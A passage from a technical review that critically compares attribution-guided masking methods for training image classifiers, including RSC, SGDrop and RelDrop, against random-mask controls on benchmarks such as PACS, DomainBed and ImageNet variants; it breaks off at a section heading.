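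Standard dropout is the random-mask control here. With both methods at a 50% rate, Excitation Dropout was more accurate by 1.3 to 7.0 points on four image and video datasets. But Zunino and colleagues also tried rates of 25% and 75%, and standard dropout did best at 75% on all four datasets. With each method at its best rate, the advantage shrinks to between 0.6 and 4.3 points. A version that ranked units by activation alone, which takes less computation because it needs no backward pass, came within 0.7 points of the full method. All the test data came from the same source as the training data.

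Zunino and colleagues also switched off up to 500 of the most relevant units in a 4,096-unit layer of trained networks. The network trained with Excitation Dropout kept more of its confidence than the others, and in a video frame of horse riding its attribution map recovered more of the original evidence. They concluded that it had learned alternative paths for the same cues in the image. Extra paths make a network more resistant to damage, but they do not help against a shortcut. If the cue is grass, a second path makes the network's reliance on grass harder to remove.

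### How Representation Self-Challenging works

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, designed Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on images from several sources or styles and is tested on a new one. RSC does not need labels identifying each image's source. Let $z$ be the features at the last convolutional layer and $S_y(z)$ the score the later layers compute for the correct class $y$. Each training step has three parts.

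1. **Locate.** Compute the gradient $g = \partial S_y / \partial z$ and find the threshold $q_p$ that separates its top $p$ per cent from the rest.
2. **Mute.** Set the features with the largest gradients to zero:

$$\tilde{z}_i = m_i z_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g_i \ge q_p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

3. **Update.** Compute the loss on $\tilde{z}$ and update the whole network, including the layers below the mask.

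In a ResNet, $z$ is a stack of 512 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of cells. RSC can mute by location, averaging the gradient over the channels and muting the cells with the highest averages in every channel. It can also mute by channel, averaging the gradient over the cells and muting the channels with the highest averages. The final version applies each method with a probability of 50%. With $p$ at 33.3%, muting by location removes about 16 of the 49 cells, and muting by channel removes about 170 of the 512 channels.

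RSC mutes features in only a third of the images in each batch, so that the network can still learn basic features from the others. Choosing the images with the highest loss worked slightly better than choosing at random. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, reports that the official code also compares the probability of the correct class with and without the mask, and keeps the mask where it lowers that probability most.

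RSC uses the gradient alone and does not multiply it by the activation, which causes a problem in a ResNet. These networks average each channel over its 49 cells and pass the averages to a single linear layer with weights $w_{yk}$, so

$$S_y = b_y + \sum_k w_{yk}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} z^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial z^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_{yk}}{49}$$

The gradient is the same at every location, so all 49 cells tie and the rule above would mute them all. Schmidt notes that muting by location, as the paper describes it, makes no sense in such a network. The official code avoids this by taking the gradients from the previous convolutional layer.

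In this formula, the gradient depends on the class but not on the image, so at each step RSC mutes the same channels for every image of a class, including channels that are inactive on a particular image. For example, if the weight for "cow" is largest on a grass channel, RSC mutes that channel even for a cow on a beach. RSC is ranking channels by the classifier's weights, so the ranking is not an attribution map for the individual image.

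RSC also uses the correct class to choose what to mask, whereas MaskTune uses the predicted class. RSC therefore leaves the misleading evidence in place when the network misclassifies an image. This is most likely to matter early in training, when mistakes are common.

### What the generalisation bound assumes

Huang and colleagues support RSC with two theoretical results. Both treat the features as fixed and consider only the classifier on top of them. The first rests on these assumptions:

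- The task has two classes, the loss counts errors, and training chooses from a finite set $\Theta$ of classifiers.
- A single classifier is optimal on every distribution of interest. This holds if the core features have the same relation to the label everywhere.
- Every such distribution comes from examples that contain only core features, by adding arbitrary other features that cancel out on average.
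- Muting changes the error of the best classifier on the training distribution by at most $\xi(p)$.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the training distribution, $\mathcal{D}$ a new one, $L$ the error rate, $\hat\theta$ the classifier that RSC learns from $n$ examples, and $\theta^\star$ the best classifier on $\mathcal{S}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat\theta;\mathcal{S}) - L(\theta^\star;\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \big(2\xi(p)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log(2|\Theta|)+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

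As stated, the inequality does not rule out failure. If a classifier that follows a shortcut has a 5% error on the training distribution and 50% on the new one, the left side is −45 points, which satisfies the bound. The proof in the appendix uses the absolute difference, which would exclude this case when $n$ is large.

The proof also assumes what RSC is meant to achieve. Its last assumption is about the features that remain after RSC mutes those with the largest gradients, but the proof applies it to examples that contain only core features. The two are the same only if RSC mutes the shortcut and spares the core features.

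The bound does not favour muting, either. If RSC mutes nothing, $\xi(0) = 0$ and the bound is at its tightest.

The second result is about the gap $\Gamma_t$ between the loss with muting and the loss without it at step $t$. Suppose that muting multiplies the loss by $\gamma_t > 1$, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small. Then

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t - \Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma_t}\Big)\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2\,\eta$$

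where $\tilde g$ is the gradient of the muted loss with respect to the weights. For example, let the loss be 0.5 without muting and 1.0 with it, so that $\gamma_t = 2$. If an update lowers the muted loss by 0.1, it lowers the ordinary loss by 0.05, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45. The derivation treats $\gamma_t$ as a constant although it depends on the weights, but Huang and colleagues did see the gap fall steadily on PACS after the first epoch.

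Muting the most important features makes $\gamma_t$ larger, so the gap closes faster than with random muting. A small gap means the classifier can do without these features. It may be using core features instead, or other features that encode the same shortcut.

### Results on PACS

Huang and colleagues compared RSC with random muting on PACS, using a ResNet-18 and averaging over five runs. Each column in the table below gives accuracy on the style held out of training. Schmidt later re-ran the official code, also over five runs, and the table includes those results.

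| Training method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Photo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.0% | 73.9% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 79.9% |
| Random muting | 79.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Muting the largest activations | 81.0% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 96.1% | 82.9% |
| RSC, original result | 83.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 85.2% |
| RSC, official code re-run | 80.4% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 93.7% | 83.1% |

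In the original experiment, random muting accounts for 1.3 points of the 5.2-point gain, and choosing features by gradient accounts for the other 3.9. Performance on sketches improved most, by 10.3 points. Huang and colleagues point out that sketch is the only style without colour, so the model may have to recognise the object itself. If colour is a shortcut in the other three styles, a successful defence would produce this result.

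However, they chose the settings by accuracy on the held-out styles. Muting 50% of the cells in 50% of the images gave an average accuracy of 82.9%. Adjusting the two percentages raised it to 84.2%, and also muting by channel raised it to 85.2%. The comparison methods also ran at their best settings, so the advantage over random muting may hold, but a user who has no images in the new style would probably get lower accuracy than these scores.

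In the re-run, RSC kept almost all of its gain on sketches but lost much of its gain on the other image types. Averaged over art, cartoons and photos, it was 0.8 points better than standard training, and on photos alone it was 2.6 points worse. If random muting would still have scored 81.2%, RSC's lead over it shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.9.

Huang and colleagues warn on their code page that reproducing their results requires the same hardware, software and random seed. They later changed RSC to introduce the muting gradually, to reduce fluctuations in the results. The trained ResNet-18 models on that page average 86.4%, so scores for nominally the same method on the same dataset span more than three points.

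RSC also improved on standard training in the paper's other experiments. On ImageNet-Sketch, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 12.0% to 16.1%. On ordinary ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.2%, which suggests that part of the benefit is general protection against overfitting. However, the ImageNet baselines seem to be PyTorch's published models, while the RSC models had 80 epochs of fine-tuning, so extra training may explain some of that ImageNet gain.

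### Re-evaluation against carefully tuned standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many gains in this field came from differences in experimental conditions. They built a test framework, DomainBed, and ran 14 algorithms on seven datasets, including RSC and standard training. They used the same image augmentation for every algorithm and tuned each one with a random search over 20 combinations of settings for every test domain. They repeated the study three times and trained 58,000 models.

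Settings are hard to choose in domain generalisation because the user has no data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three ways of choosing them. The third uses data from the test domain, so it is not available in practice.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | PACS, standard | PACS, RSC | Seven datasets, standard | Seven datasets, RSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 85.5% | 85.2% | 66.6% | 66.1% |
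| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 83.0% | 82.6% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 86.7% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 68.2% |

RSC scored half a point below standard training on average under all three ways of choosing settings. The original paper had reported a 4.5-point advantage on PACS, also with ResNet-50 (87.8% against 83.3%). In DomainBed, with the first way of choosing settings, the baseline was 2.2 points higher than in the original paper and RSC was 2.6 points lower. Better augmentation may explain the improved baseline, since standard training without it scored 83.2%. Choosing settings on the test domain recovers only one of the 2.6 points that RSC lost, and it also helps standard training.

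DomainBed includes one dataset with a planted shortcut, Colored MNIST. The digit's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every domain, while the reliability of its colour varies between domains. A model that used only shape would therefore score about 75% in each domain. Standard training averaged 51.5% and RSC 51.7%. As with the other coloured digits, hiding a location hides both colour and shape. Muting by channel could in principle separate them, but RSC still gained almost nothing over standard training.

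Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim to have refuted the original results, and they accept that a stronger implementation might beat their baseline. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds do not reproduce its published results, because they generate different settings in the random search. DomainBed's networks also start from weights trained on ImageNet, since datasets such as PACS are too small for training from scratch. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, is concerned that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, and suggests starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned without labels, instead. Neither problem obviously disadvantages RSC relative to standard training.

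Schmidt added RSC to DomainBed himself and lists the same DomainBed scores for it. His table is therefore not a second independent re-evaluation, but his re-run of the official code is separate evidence.

Schmidt also tested whether a better map would help. His variant, DivCAM, replaces the plain gradient with a Grad-CAM map and masks the images that the network already classifies most confidently. A version that masks more images as training proceeds averaged 63.4% on five DomainBed datasets, which is better than RSC (62.7%) but about the same as standard training with no mask (63.3%). Schmidt observed that tuning the learning-rate schedule often improved accuracy more than switching to a better algorithm.

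### SGDrop and the narrowing of attribution maps

*The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) first examines how Grad-CAM maps change during ordinary training. The researchers trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with about 10,000 images in ten classes, and computed the maps after every epoch. Early on, the maps covered most of the main object. As training continued, they shrank to small details, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

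The researchers suspected that the network was overfitting to these details. The two trends occurred together, but this does not establish that one caused the other. The measure of narrowing can also mislead, because it is the share of pixels whose score exceeds half of the map's maximum. That share falls when one peak grows taller, even if the network uses the rest of the image as much as before.

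Their remedy, SGDrop (saliency-guided dropout), splits the network into an encoder, which produces features $z$, and a classifier $\psi$. The attribution for class $c$ is

$$A(z,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla_z \psi_c(z) \odot z\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. This is gradient times input, applied to internal features and limited to positive contributions. Unlike Grad-CAM, it gives every unit its own score instead of averaging over channels. SGDrop mutes the units with the top share $\rho$ of scores for the correct class and trains on the remaining features:

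$$\ell = -\log \psi_c\big(z \odot \mathbb{1}[A(z,c) \le q_\rho]\big)$$

Here $\psi_c$ stands for the predicted probability of class $c$, and $q_\rho$ is the score that separates the top share from the rest.

The default $\rho$ is 1%, or about 250 of the 25,000 units in the last feature map of VGG16. Standard dropout usually removes 20% to 70% of a layer. The small mask is meant to stop the network from relying on a few units while leaving most of the others active.

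SGDrop computes the masks with a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the original's weights over recent training steps, so the masks change gradually. Without this copy, VGG16 still gained 13.3 points on Imagenette, but ResNet-50 gained only 0.3 points there and lost 1.6 on RSICD, a set of satellite and aerial images. With the copy, ResNet-50 improved on both datasets. The whole procedure adds about a third to training time.

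The next table gives test accuracy. Imagewoof is another ten-class subset of ImageNet, and RESISC45 and PatternNet are further sets of aerial images.

| Dataset | VGG16, standard | VGG16, dropout | VGG16, SGDrop | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, SGDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 67.2% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Imagewoof | 43.7% | 38.9% | 59.6% | 45.8% | 53.6% |
| RSICD | 55.6% | 58.4% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 71.1% |
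| RESISC45 | 59.3% | 68.1% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| PatternNet | 90.4% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, no augmentation | 39.5% | 47.4% | 58.8% | 67.8% | 68.7% |

SGDrop's gains are very large for VGG16 and smaller for ResNet-50. The researchers found no significant improvement on full ImageNet, where standard dropout also reached 68.7%. With ResNet-50 on RSICD and RESISC45, other methods that use attribution maps outperformed SGDrop. Excitation Dropout scored only 68.5% on Imagenette with VGG16, so muting by probability at a 50% rate helped far less than always muting the top 1%.

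The difference between the networks may come from how they use the last feature map. VGG16 passes it to large fully connected layers, which can give a large weight to a single unit at a single location. ResNet-50 averages each channel over all locations first, so no single unit can dominate to the same extent. The experiments with the small datasets also used no augmentation beyond resizing the images, which leaves more overfitting for SGDrop to correct.

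None of these experiments includes a control that mutes the same share of units at random. Standard dropout removed 50% of the units and SGDrop 1%, so the two methods differ in how many units they mute as well as which ones. Muting a random 1% would probably have done little, and that result would have supported the value of the attribution scores.

### When SGDrop mutes too much

VGG networks tolerate only a little targeted muting. In tests on Imagenette and RSICD, VGG16 still trained well at a muting rate of 2.5%. At 5%, its accuracy was 9.75% in every run on one dataset, while on the other it averaged 18% and varied widely between runs. At 7.5%, its accuracy on the second dataset was also the same in every run, at 6.04%. These identical scores suggest that the network predicted the same class for every image. ResNet-50 trained normally at rates up to 10% and lost about five percentage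 points of accuracy at 20% on one of the datasets.

Dropout can remove half of a layer because the other half usually contains enough evidence for the class. SGDrop removes the best evidence every time, so a much smaller mask can leave the network with nothing useful to learn from. When the researchers raised the drop rate gradually from 1% to 10%, VGG16 reached 81.8% on Imagenette and 78.8% on RSICD, slightly better than with a fixed 1%, but on Imagewoof the gradual increase lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 56.0%. A user would have to tune the rate for each network and dataset.

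### Wider maps and in-distribution tests

SGDrop widened the maps. On ImageNet test images, the area above half the maximum covered 1% of the image for a standard VGG16, 2% with dropout and 14% with SGDrop. The share of active units in the last feature map rose from 9% to 58%. Some widening is to be expected, because SGDrop trains the network to do without its highest-scoring units, and the area measure depends on high peaks in a similar kind of map.

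Comparing the maps with hand-drawn boxes around the objects is more informative. The researchers drew a box around the high-scoring region of each map and counted a hit if its overlap with the object's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The hit rate was 0.32 for standard training, 0.39 for dropout and 0.83 for SGDrop. The wider maps therefore tended to fit the object rather than spread over the whole picture. However, a map that fits the object can still include a shortcut on it, such as a colour or a logo.

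The researchers saw less narrowing in early experiments with a vision transformer, and they expect SGDrop to help less there.

Nearly all of the accuracy tests are in-distribution. They show that SGDrop reduces overfitting, especially in VGG16, but not that it reduces reliance on shortcuts. The closest to a test under distribution shift is a transfer experiment, in which the researchers trained VGG16 on RESISC45, froze its feature layers and trained a new classification layer on RSICD. Accuracy was 70.4% with SGDrop, 65.7% with dropout and 64.2% with standard training. Because the new layer learned from RSICD's labels, it could discard any feature that no longer predicted them, which a deployed model cannot do.

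## RelDrop: occluding the most relevant region throughout training

RelDrop, short for relevance-driven input dropout, chooses new masks for every batch, as SGDrop does, but it hides part of the image itself. Gururaj and colleagues changed one step of random erasing so that the erased rectangle covers the most relevant pixel instead of a random place. They ran both RelDrop and random erasing on every image dataset, which provides a random-mask control that SGDrop lacked.

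Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, introduced random erasing to help networks recognise partly covered objects. The method erases a rectangle that usually covers between 2% and 40% of the image. Erasing scattered single pixels instead did not improve accuracy in their tests.

### How RelDrop masks an image

Training starts from a network that someone has already trained in the usual way. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

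1. Compute an LRP map with the network's current weights, which takes one extra backward pass.
2. Add up the scores of the three colour channels, so that each pixel has one score, and find the pixel with the highest score.
3. Leave the image unchanged with probability 0.5. Otherwise draw a random area $S_O$, up to 40% of the image, and a random ratio of height to width $r_O$, between 0.3 and 3.3. The rectangle then has the height and width

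$$H_O = \sqrt{S_O \cdot r_O}, \qquad W_O = \sqrt{S_O / r_O}$$

4. Centre the rectangle on the most relevant pixel, fill it with the dataset's mean colour, and train on the result with the original label.

In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a rectangle that covers 20% of the area and is twice as high as it is wide measures about 142 by 71 pixels. The mean colour seems a reasonable fill. Zhong and colleagues tested four fills for random erasing and found that the mean colour and random pixel values worked about equally well, and that both did better than black or white.

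Gururaj and colleagues deliberately kept the random size and the 50% rate because they suspected that a network would not train well if its most informative features were always missing. This seems to have happened to VGG16 when SGDrop muted 5% of its units.

RelDrop's masks may differ in size from those of random erasing. Random erasing uses the chosen pixel as the top-left corner of the rectangle, and draws again if the rectangle would extend past the right or bottom edge of the image. RelDrop centres the rectangle on the most relevant pixel, but its published pseudocode applies the same test, as if the full width and height lay to the right of and below that pixel, when only half of each does. If the most relevant pixel is in the middle of the image, the mask can therefore cover at most a quarter of the image, whereas random erasing can cover 40%.

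### ResNet-50 against random erasing

The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50. All three versions also used random flips and crops. Each CIFAR figure is an average over three runs, and each ImageNet figure comes from a single run. ImageNet-1k is the standard ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes. The results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A come from the same fine-tuned networks.

| Test set | No erasing | Random erasing | RelDrop | Gain from aiming the mask |
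|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.41% ± 0.12 | 95.63% ± 0.14 | 95.93% ± 0.11 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.01% ± 0.35 | 79.72% ± 0.42 | 80.35% ± 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-1k | 79.19% | 79.45% | 79.94% | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.85% | 37.88% | 38.65% | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.37% | 8.69% | 9.17% | 0.48 |

RelDrop did best on all five test sets, but it beat training without erasing by less than one point on every set except CIFAR-100, where the gain was 1.34 points. Random erasing gained almost nothing on ImageNet-R. Averaged across the four networks that Gururaj and colleagues tested (ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101), it left accuracy on ImageNet-R unchanged, while RelDrop raised it by 0.82 points. On ImageNet-1k, random erasing gained 0.24 points on average and RelDrop gained 0.74. So aiming the mask at the most relevant region accounts for about two thirds of RelDrop's gain on ordinary test images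 and all of it on images in a new style.

These scores come from one run per network, so it is unknown how much they would vary if the training were repeated. RelDrop did beat random erasing with all four networks on all three ImageNet test sets, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. However, other parts of the set-up favour RelDrop.

- **Tuning.** The value of $\epsilon$ in LRP affects which pixel comes out on top. Gururaj and colleagues tried eight values with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used the best one, 0.001, in their final experiments. With the worst value, RelDrop's accuracy was close to that of random erasing. Random erasing ran at its recommended settings.
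- **Computing time.** RelDrop takes 2 to 2.5 times as long to train as random erasing, mostly because of the extra backward pass. In the time RelDrop needs for 50 epochs, random erasing could run for at least 100, and the paper has no such comparison.
- **Starting point.** Random erasing may help more when a network uses it from the start. Zhong and colleagues trained a similar 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10, and random erasing raised its accuracy from 94.83% to 95.69%. In the RelDrop experiments, which fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18, random erasing reached 95.27% and RelDrop 95.70%.

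### The figures for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Gururaj and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 8.83% on ImageNet-A. This is an average of four ratios, and it corresponds to 0.65 percentage points:

| Network | No erasing | Random erasing | RelDrop | Gain over no erasing, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.67% | 1.72% | 1.91% | 0.24 | 14.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.95% | 3.97% | 4.05% | 0.10 | 2.5% |
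| ResNet-50 | 8.37% | 8.69% | 9.17% | 0.80 | 9.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 16.61% | 17.02% | 18.08% | 1.47 | 8.9% |
| Average | 7.65% | 7.85% | 8.30% | 0.65 | 8.8% |

The relative gain is largest for ResNet-18 because its baseline accuracy was so low. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so 0.24 points is 18 more correctly classified images. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, without any erasing, raised accuracy by 8.24 points, about ten times as much as RelDrop added to ResNet-50.

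The scores are low because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected images for the dataset from websites such as Flickr and kept only those that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Some of the mistakes seem to come from shortcuts, such as relying on snow to recognise shovels or on feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Others come from overly broad concepts, as when a network mistakes thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). Fixing either kind of mistake could raise a network's score on ImageNet-A.

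The RelDrop paper also lists "accuracy" on ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images were chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of those classes. Since none of the classes is correct for these images, accuracy in the usual sense would always be zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-O to test whether a network is less confident about unfamiliar things. They mixed its images with ordinary ImageNet images and measured how well low confidence picks out the unfamiliar ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Random guessing scores about 16.7%, and they measured 16.2% for ResNet-50 and 18.0% for ResNet-152.

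The figures in the RelDrop paper lie between 15.6% and 22.7%, so they are probably mislabelled AUPR scores. If so, ResNet-18 did slightly worse than chance with every training method. RelDrop's average gain over training without erasing was 0.10 points, which is too small to mean much from single runs.

### Removing points from three-dimensional shapes

Gururaj and colleagues also applied RelDrop to point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, like the output of a laser scanner. They trained PointNet++, a network for point clouds, from scratch on two collections of shapes, ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, with 1,024 points per shape. They removed points by moving them to the origin, (0, 0, 0).

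These experiments mix targeted and random removal. Let $R_i$ be the relevance of point $i$, rescaled so that the least relevant point in the shape has 0 and the most relevant has 1, and let $v_i$ be a random number between 0 and 1. The algorithm removes the point if

$$\alpha v_i + (1-\alpha) R_i \ge 1 - \beta$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the choice is entirely random, and with $\alpha = 0$ it depends only on relevance. The paper describes $\beta$ as the share of points removed. That is true only for random removal, where each point goes with probability $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$, the algorithm removes every point whose relevance is at least $1-\beta$, which could be a handful of points or nearly all of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule becomes $v_i + R_i \ge 2(1-\beta)$, so the chance of removal is

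$$P_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ R_i + 2\beta - 1)\big)$$

The next table gives the chance of removal for points of low, middling and high relevance, followed by test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Removal | $\beta$ | $R_i=0$ | $R_i=0.5$ | $R_i=1$ | ModelNet40 | ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.94% | 98.22% |
| Random ($\alpha=1$) | 0.15 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 91.74% | 98.73% |
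| Mixed ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 92.41% | 98.79% |
| By relevance ($\alpha=0$) | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 92.34% | 98.85% |
| Random | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 91.52% | 98.46% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 92.30% | 98.66% |
| By relevance | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 91.75% | 98.52% |
| Random | 0.85 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 91.13% | 98.26% |
| Mixed | 0.85 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 59.73% | 95.67% |
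| By relevance | 0.85 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 64.79% | 95.89% |

At $\beta = 0.85$, removal by relevance alone cut accuracy on ModelNet40 to 65%, while random removal left it at 91%. The 15% of points that random removal leaves, about 150, probably still outline the whole object. Removal by relevance takes away every point above a low threshold, and the remaining points may carry little information about the class. The network then trains on these points but has to classify complete shapes at test time. Mixing did not prevent the drop, because at this setting it removes every point with a relevance of 0.3 or more and at least 70% of the others.

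Gururaj and colleagues conclude that an equal mix of targeted and random removal works best. The evidence is clearest at $\beta = 0.5$, where the mix beat both alternatives on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet. At that setting, the formula makes a point's chance of removal equal to its relevance. A point with a relevance of 0.8 is removed four times out of five, so the network has to learn to work without it but still receives it one time in five. Removal by relevance alone hides every point above 0.5 each time the shape appears in training, until the attribution map changes.

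At $\beta = 0.15$, the mix and purely targeted removal perform almost equally, and each is ahead on one dataset. The best result on ModelNet40 is only 0.47 points above training without removal, and the spread between runs was about 0.4 points. The paper also reports gains of 0.74 points on ModelNet40 and 0.61 on ShapeNet in class accuracy, which averages over classes instead of shapes. The ModelNet40 gain came from purely targeted removal, while the mix gained 0.53 points there.

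### The point-removal test

Gururaj and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned to use more of each shape by removing points from the ModelNet40 test shapes, starting with the most relevant. They removed 32 points at a time and measured accuracy after each step.

The network trained with the mix at $\beta = 0.15$ stayed about 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the one trained without removal until 40% of the input points were removed. With 55% removed, the network trained without removal had about 55% accuracy, the lowest of all the networks. The network trained with the mix at $\beta = 0.5$ started slightly lower but did best once more than a quarter of the points were missing.

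This supports the claim that the networks could use other points when the most relevant ones were missing. But random removal also helped. With three quarters of the points removed, a network trained with random removal at $\beta = 0.5$ did better than the mix at $\beta = 0.15$, which had the highest accuracy on complete shapes. The test also closely resembles the training, since both remove relevant points. As with Excitation Dropout, a network that can do without some of its evidence may still be using a shortcut if the shortcut is spread over many points.

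### Whether the attribution falls on the object

Hiding the most relevant region could push a network from the object to the background. Gururaj and colleagues checked for this with relevance rank accuracy, which compares the attribution map with a hand-made outline of the object. If the object covers $K$ pixels, the measure takes the $K$ pixels with the highest scores and counts how many lie on the object:

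$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap \text{object}|}{K}$$

If an object covers 1,000 pixels and 620 of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels lie on it, the result is 62%. For a random map, the result would on average be the percentage of the image that the object covers. The table gives the averages over 12,419 images from ImageNet-S.

| Network | No erasing | Random erasing | RelDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
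| ResNet-18 | 59.68% | 59.72% | 60.02% |
| ResNet-34 | 58.83% | 59.19% | 59.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.74% | 62.23% | 62.47% |
| ResNet-101 | 56.89% | 57.91% | 57.72% |

RelDrop did not push the networks towards the background. It raised the score by an average of 0.65 points over no erasing, but random erasing raised it by 0.48. Aiming the mask at the most relevant region therefore added less than 0.2 points on average, and with ResNet-101 it lowered the score slightly. As far as this measure can detect, a shift of attention from background to object cannot explain much of RelDrop's 0.8-point gain on ImageNet-R.

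Another explanation from Gururaj and colleagues is that RelDrop makes the network use a wider range of internal features. In the later layers of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, RelDrop tended to spread relevance over more channels, whereas random erasing often concentrated it, especially in ResNet-50. This could help with unfamiliar styles, since a painting may lack some of a photograph's textures but keep the shapes. However, their measure of this spread divides each channel's relevance by the top channel's, so it also rises if the top channel merely becomes less dominant.

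### A less favourable test with fixed masks

RelDrop seems to have had no revision or direct follow-up since its 2025 preprint. The closest independent test is *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp, 2026), which compared occluding squares placed at random, over salient regions and over low-scoring regions. Its saliency maps came from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first.

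They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100, using each image and four or eight masked copies of it. The table gives validation accuracy with four copies, averaged over three runs. Without masked copies, accuracy was 62.65%.

| Share of the image hidden | Random place | Low-scoring region | Salient region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.76% | 62.88% | 60.80% |
| 10% | 62.26% | 63.51% | 58.85% |
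| 20% | 59.47% | 63.05% | 54.07% |
| 30% | 53.98% | 59.95% | 47.26% |

Hiding salient regions did worse than hiding random ones in all eight combinations of size and number of copies, by 1.5 to 7.1 points. On images made from malware code, hiding salient regions also had the lower average in all eight, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. RelDrop, by contrast, beat random erasing by half a point with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

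The two methods differ in several ways that could explain this. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed their maps once, from a separate, already trained network, and kept each mask in the same place in every epoch. RelDrop recomputes its maps, so its mask can move when the network starts to rely on something else. RelDrop also leaves half of the images whole, whereas the other experiment left only one in five or one in nine whole. And RelDrop starts from a trained network, which has already learned the features that the mask hides. Changing one of these at a time would show which of them matters, and in particular whether recomputing the maps is worth the extra computation.

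The good results from occluding low-scoring regions fit the concern in *IPF-RDA* (2025) that erasing may remove the areas a network needs to identify the class. But a mask that avoids everything the network relies on also leaves any shortcut visible. It may raise accuracy on ordinary test images, as it did on CIFAR-100 with small squares, without discouraging use of the shortcut.

### No test with a known shortcut

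Gururaj and colleagues did not test RelDrop on any dataset with a known, planted shortcut, so its effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown. The method could fail on such a dataset even if the map highlighted the shortcut every time.

Suppose a small logo in the training images predicts the label, and the network relies on it. RelDrop would hide the logo in about half of the images, which would push the network to learn the object as well. But the logo would still predict the label in the other half, so the network could still rely on it when it is visible and misclassify test images with misleading logos. MaskTune avoids this problem because it fine-tunes only on masked images. A test like MaskTune's blue squares, with the link between square and label reversed at test time, would show whether RelDrop also needs to fine-tune only on masked images.

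## Masked counterfactual images for pretrained models: Xiao et al. and SS-CA

Fine-tuning can make a network rely more on shortcuts. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is the usual example. It was trained on 400 million images paired with text, and it can classify images without any training on the task (zero-shot classification) by choosing the class whose phrase best matches the image.

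In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP whose vision transformer splits each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the model's ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 69.3% to 57.0% and on ImageNet-A from 31.4% to 20.0%. They used masked images to try to keep the ImageNet gain without losing accuracy on the other two datasets.

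Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA), which appeared in 2025 and was much revised in 2026, also trains pretrained networks on masked images. It uses more computation to choose the mask and keeps the original label. Both methods treat a masked image as a counterfactual, meaning the image as it might have looked if one factor had been different.

### The causal model

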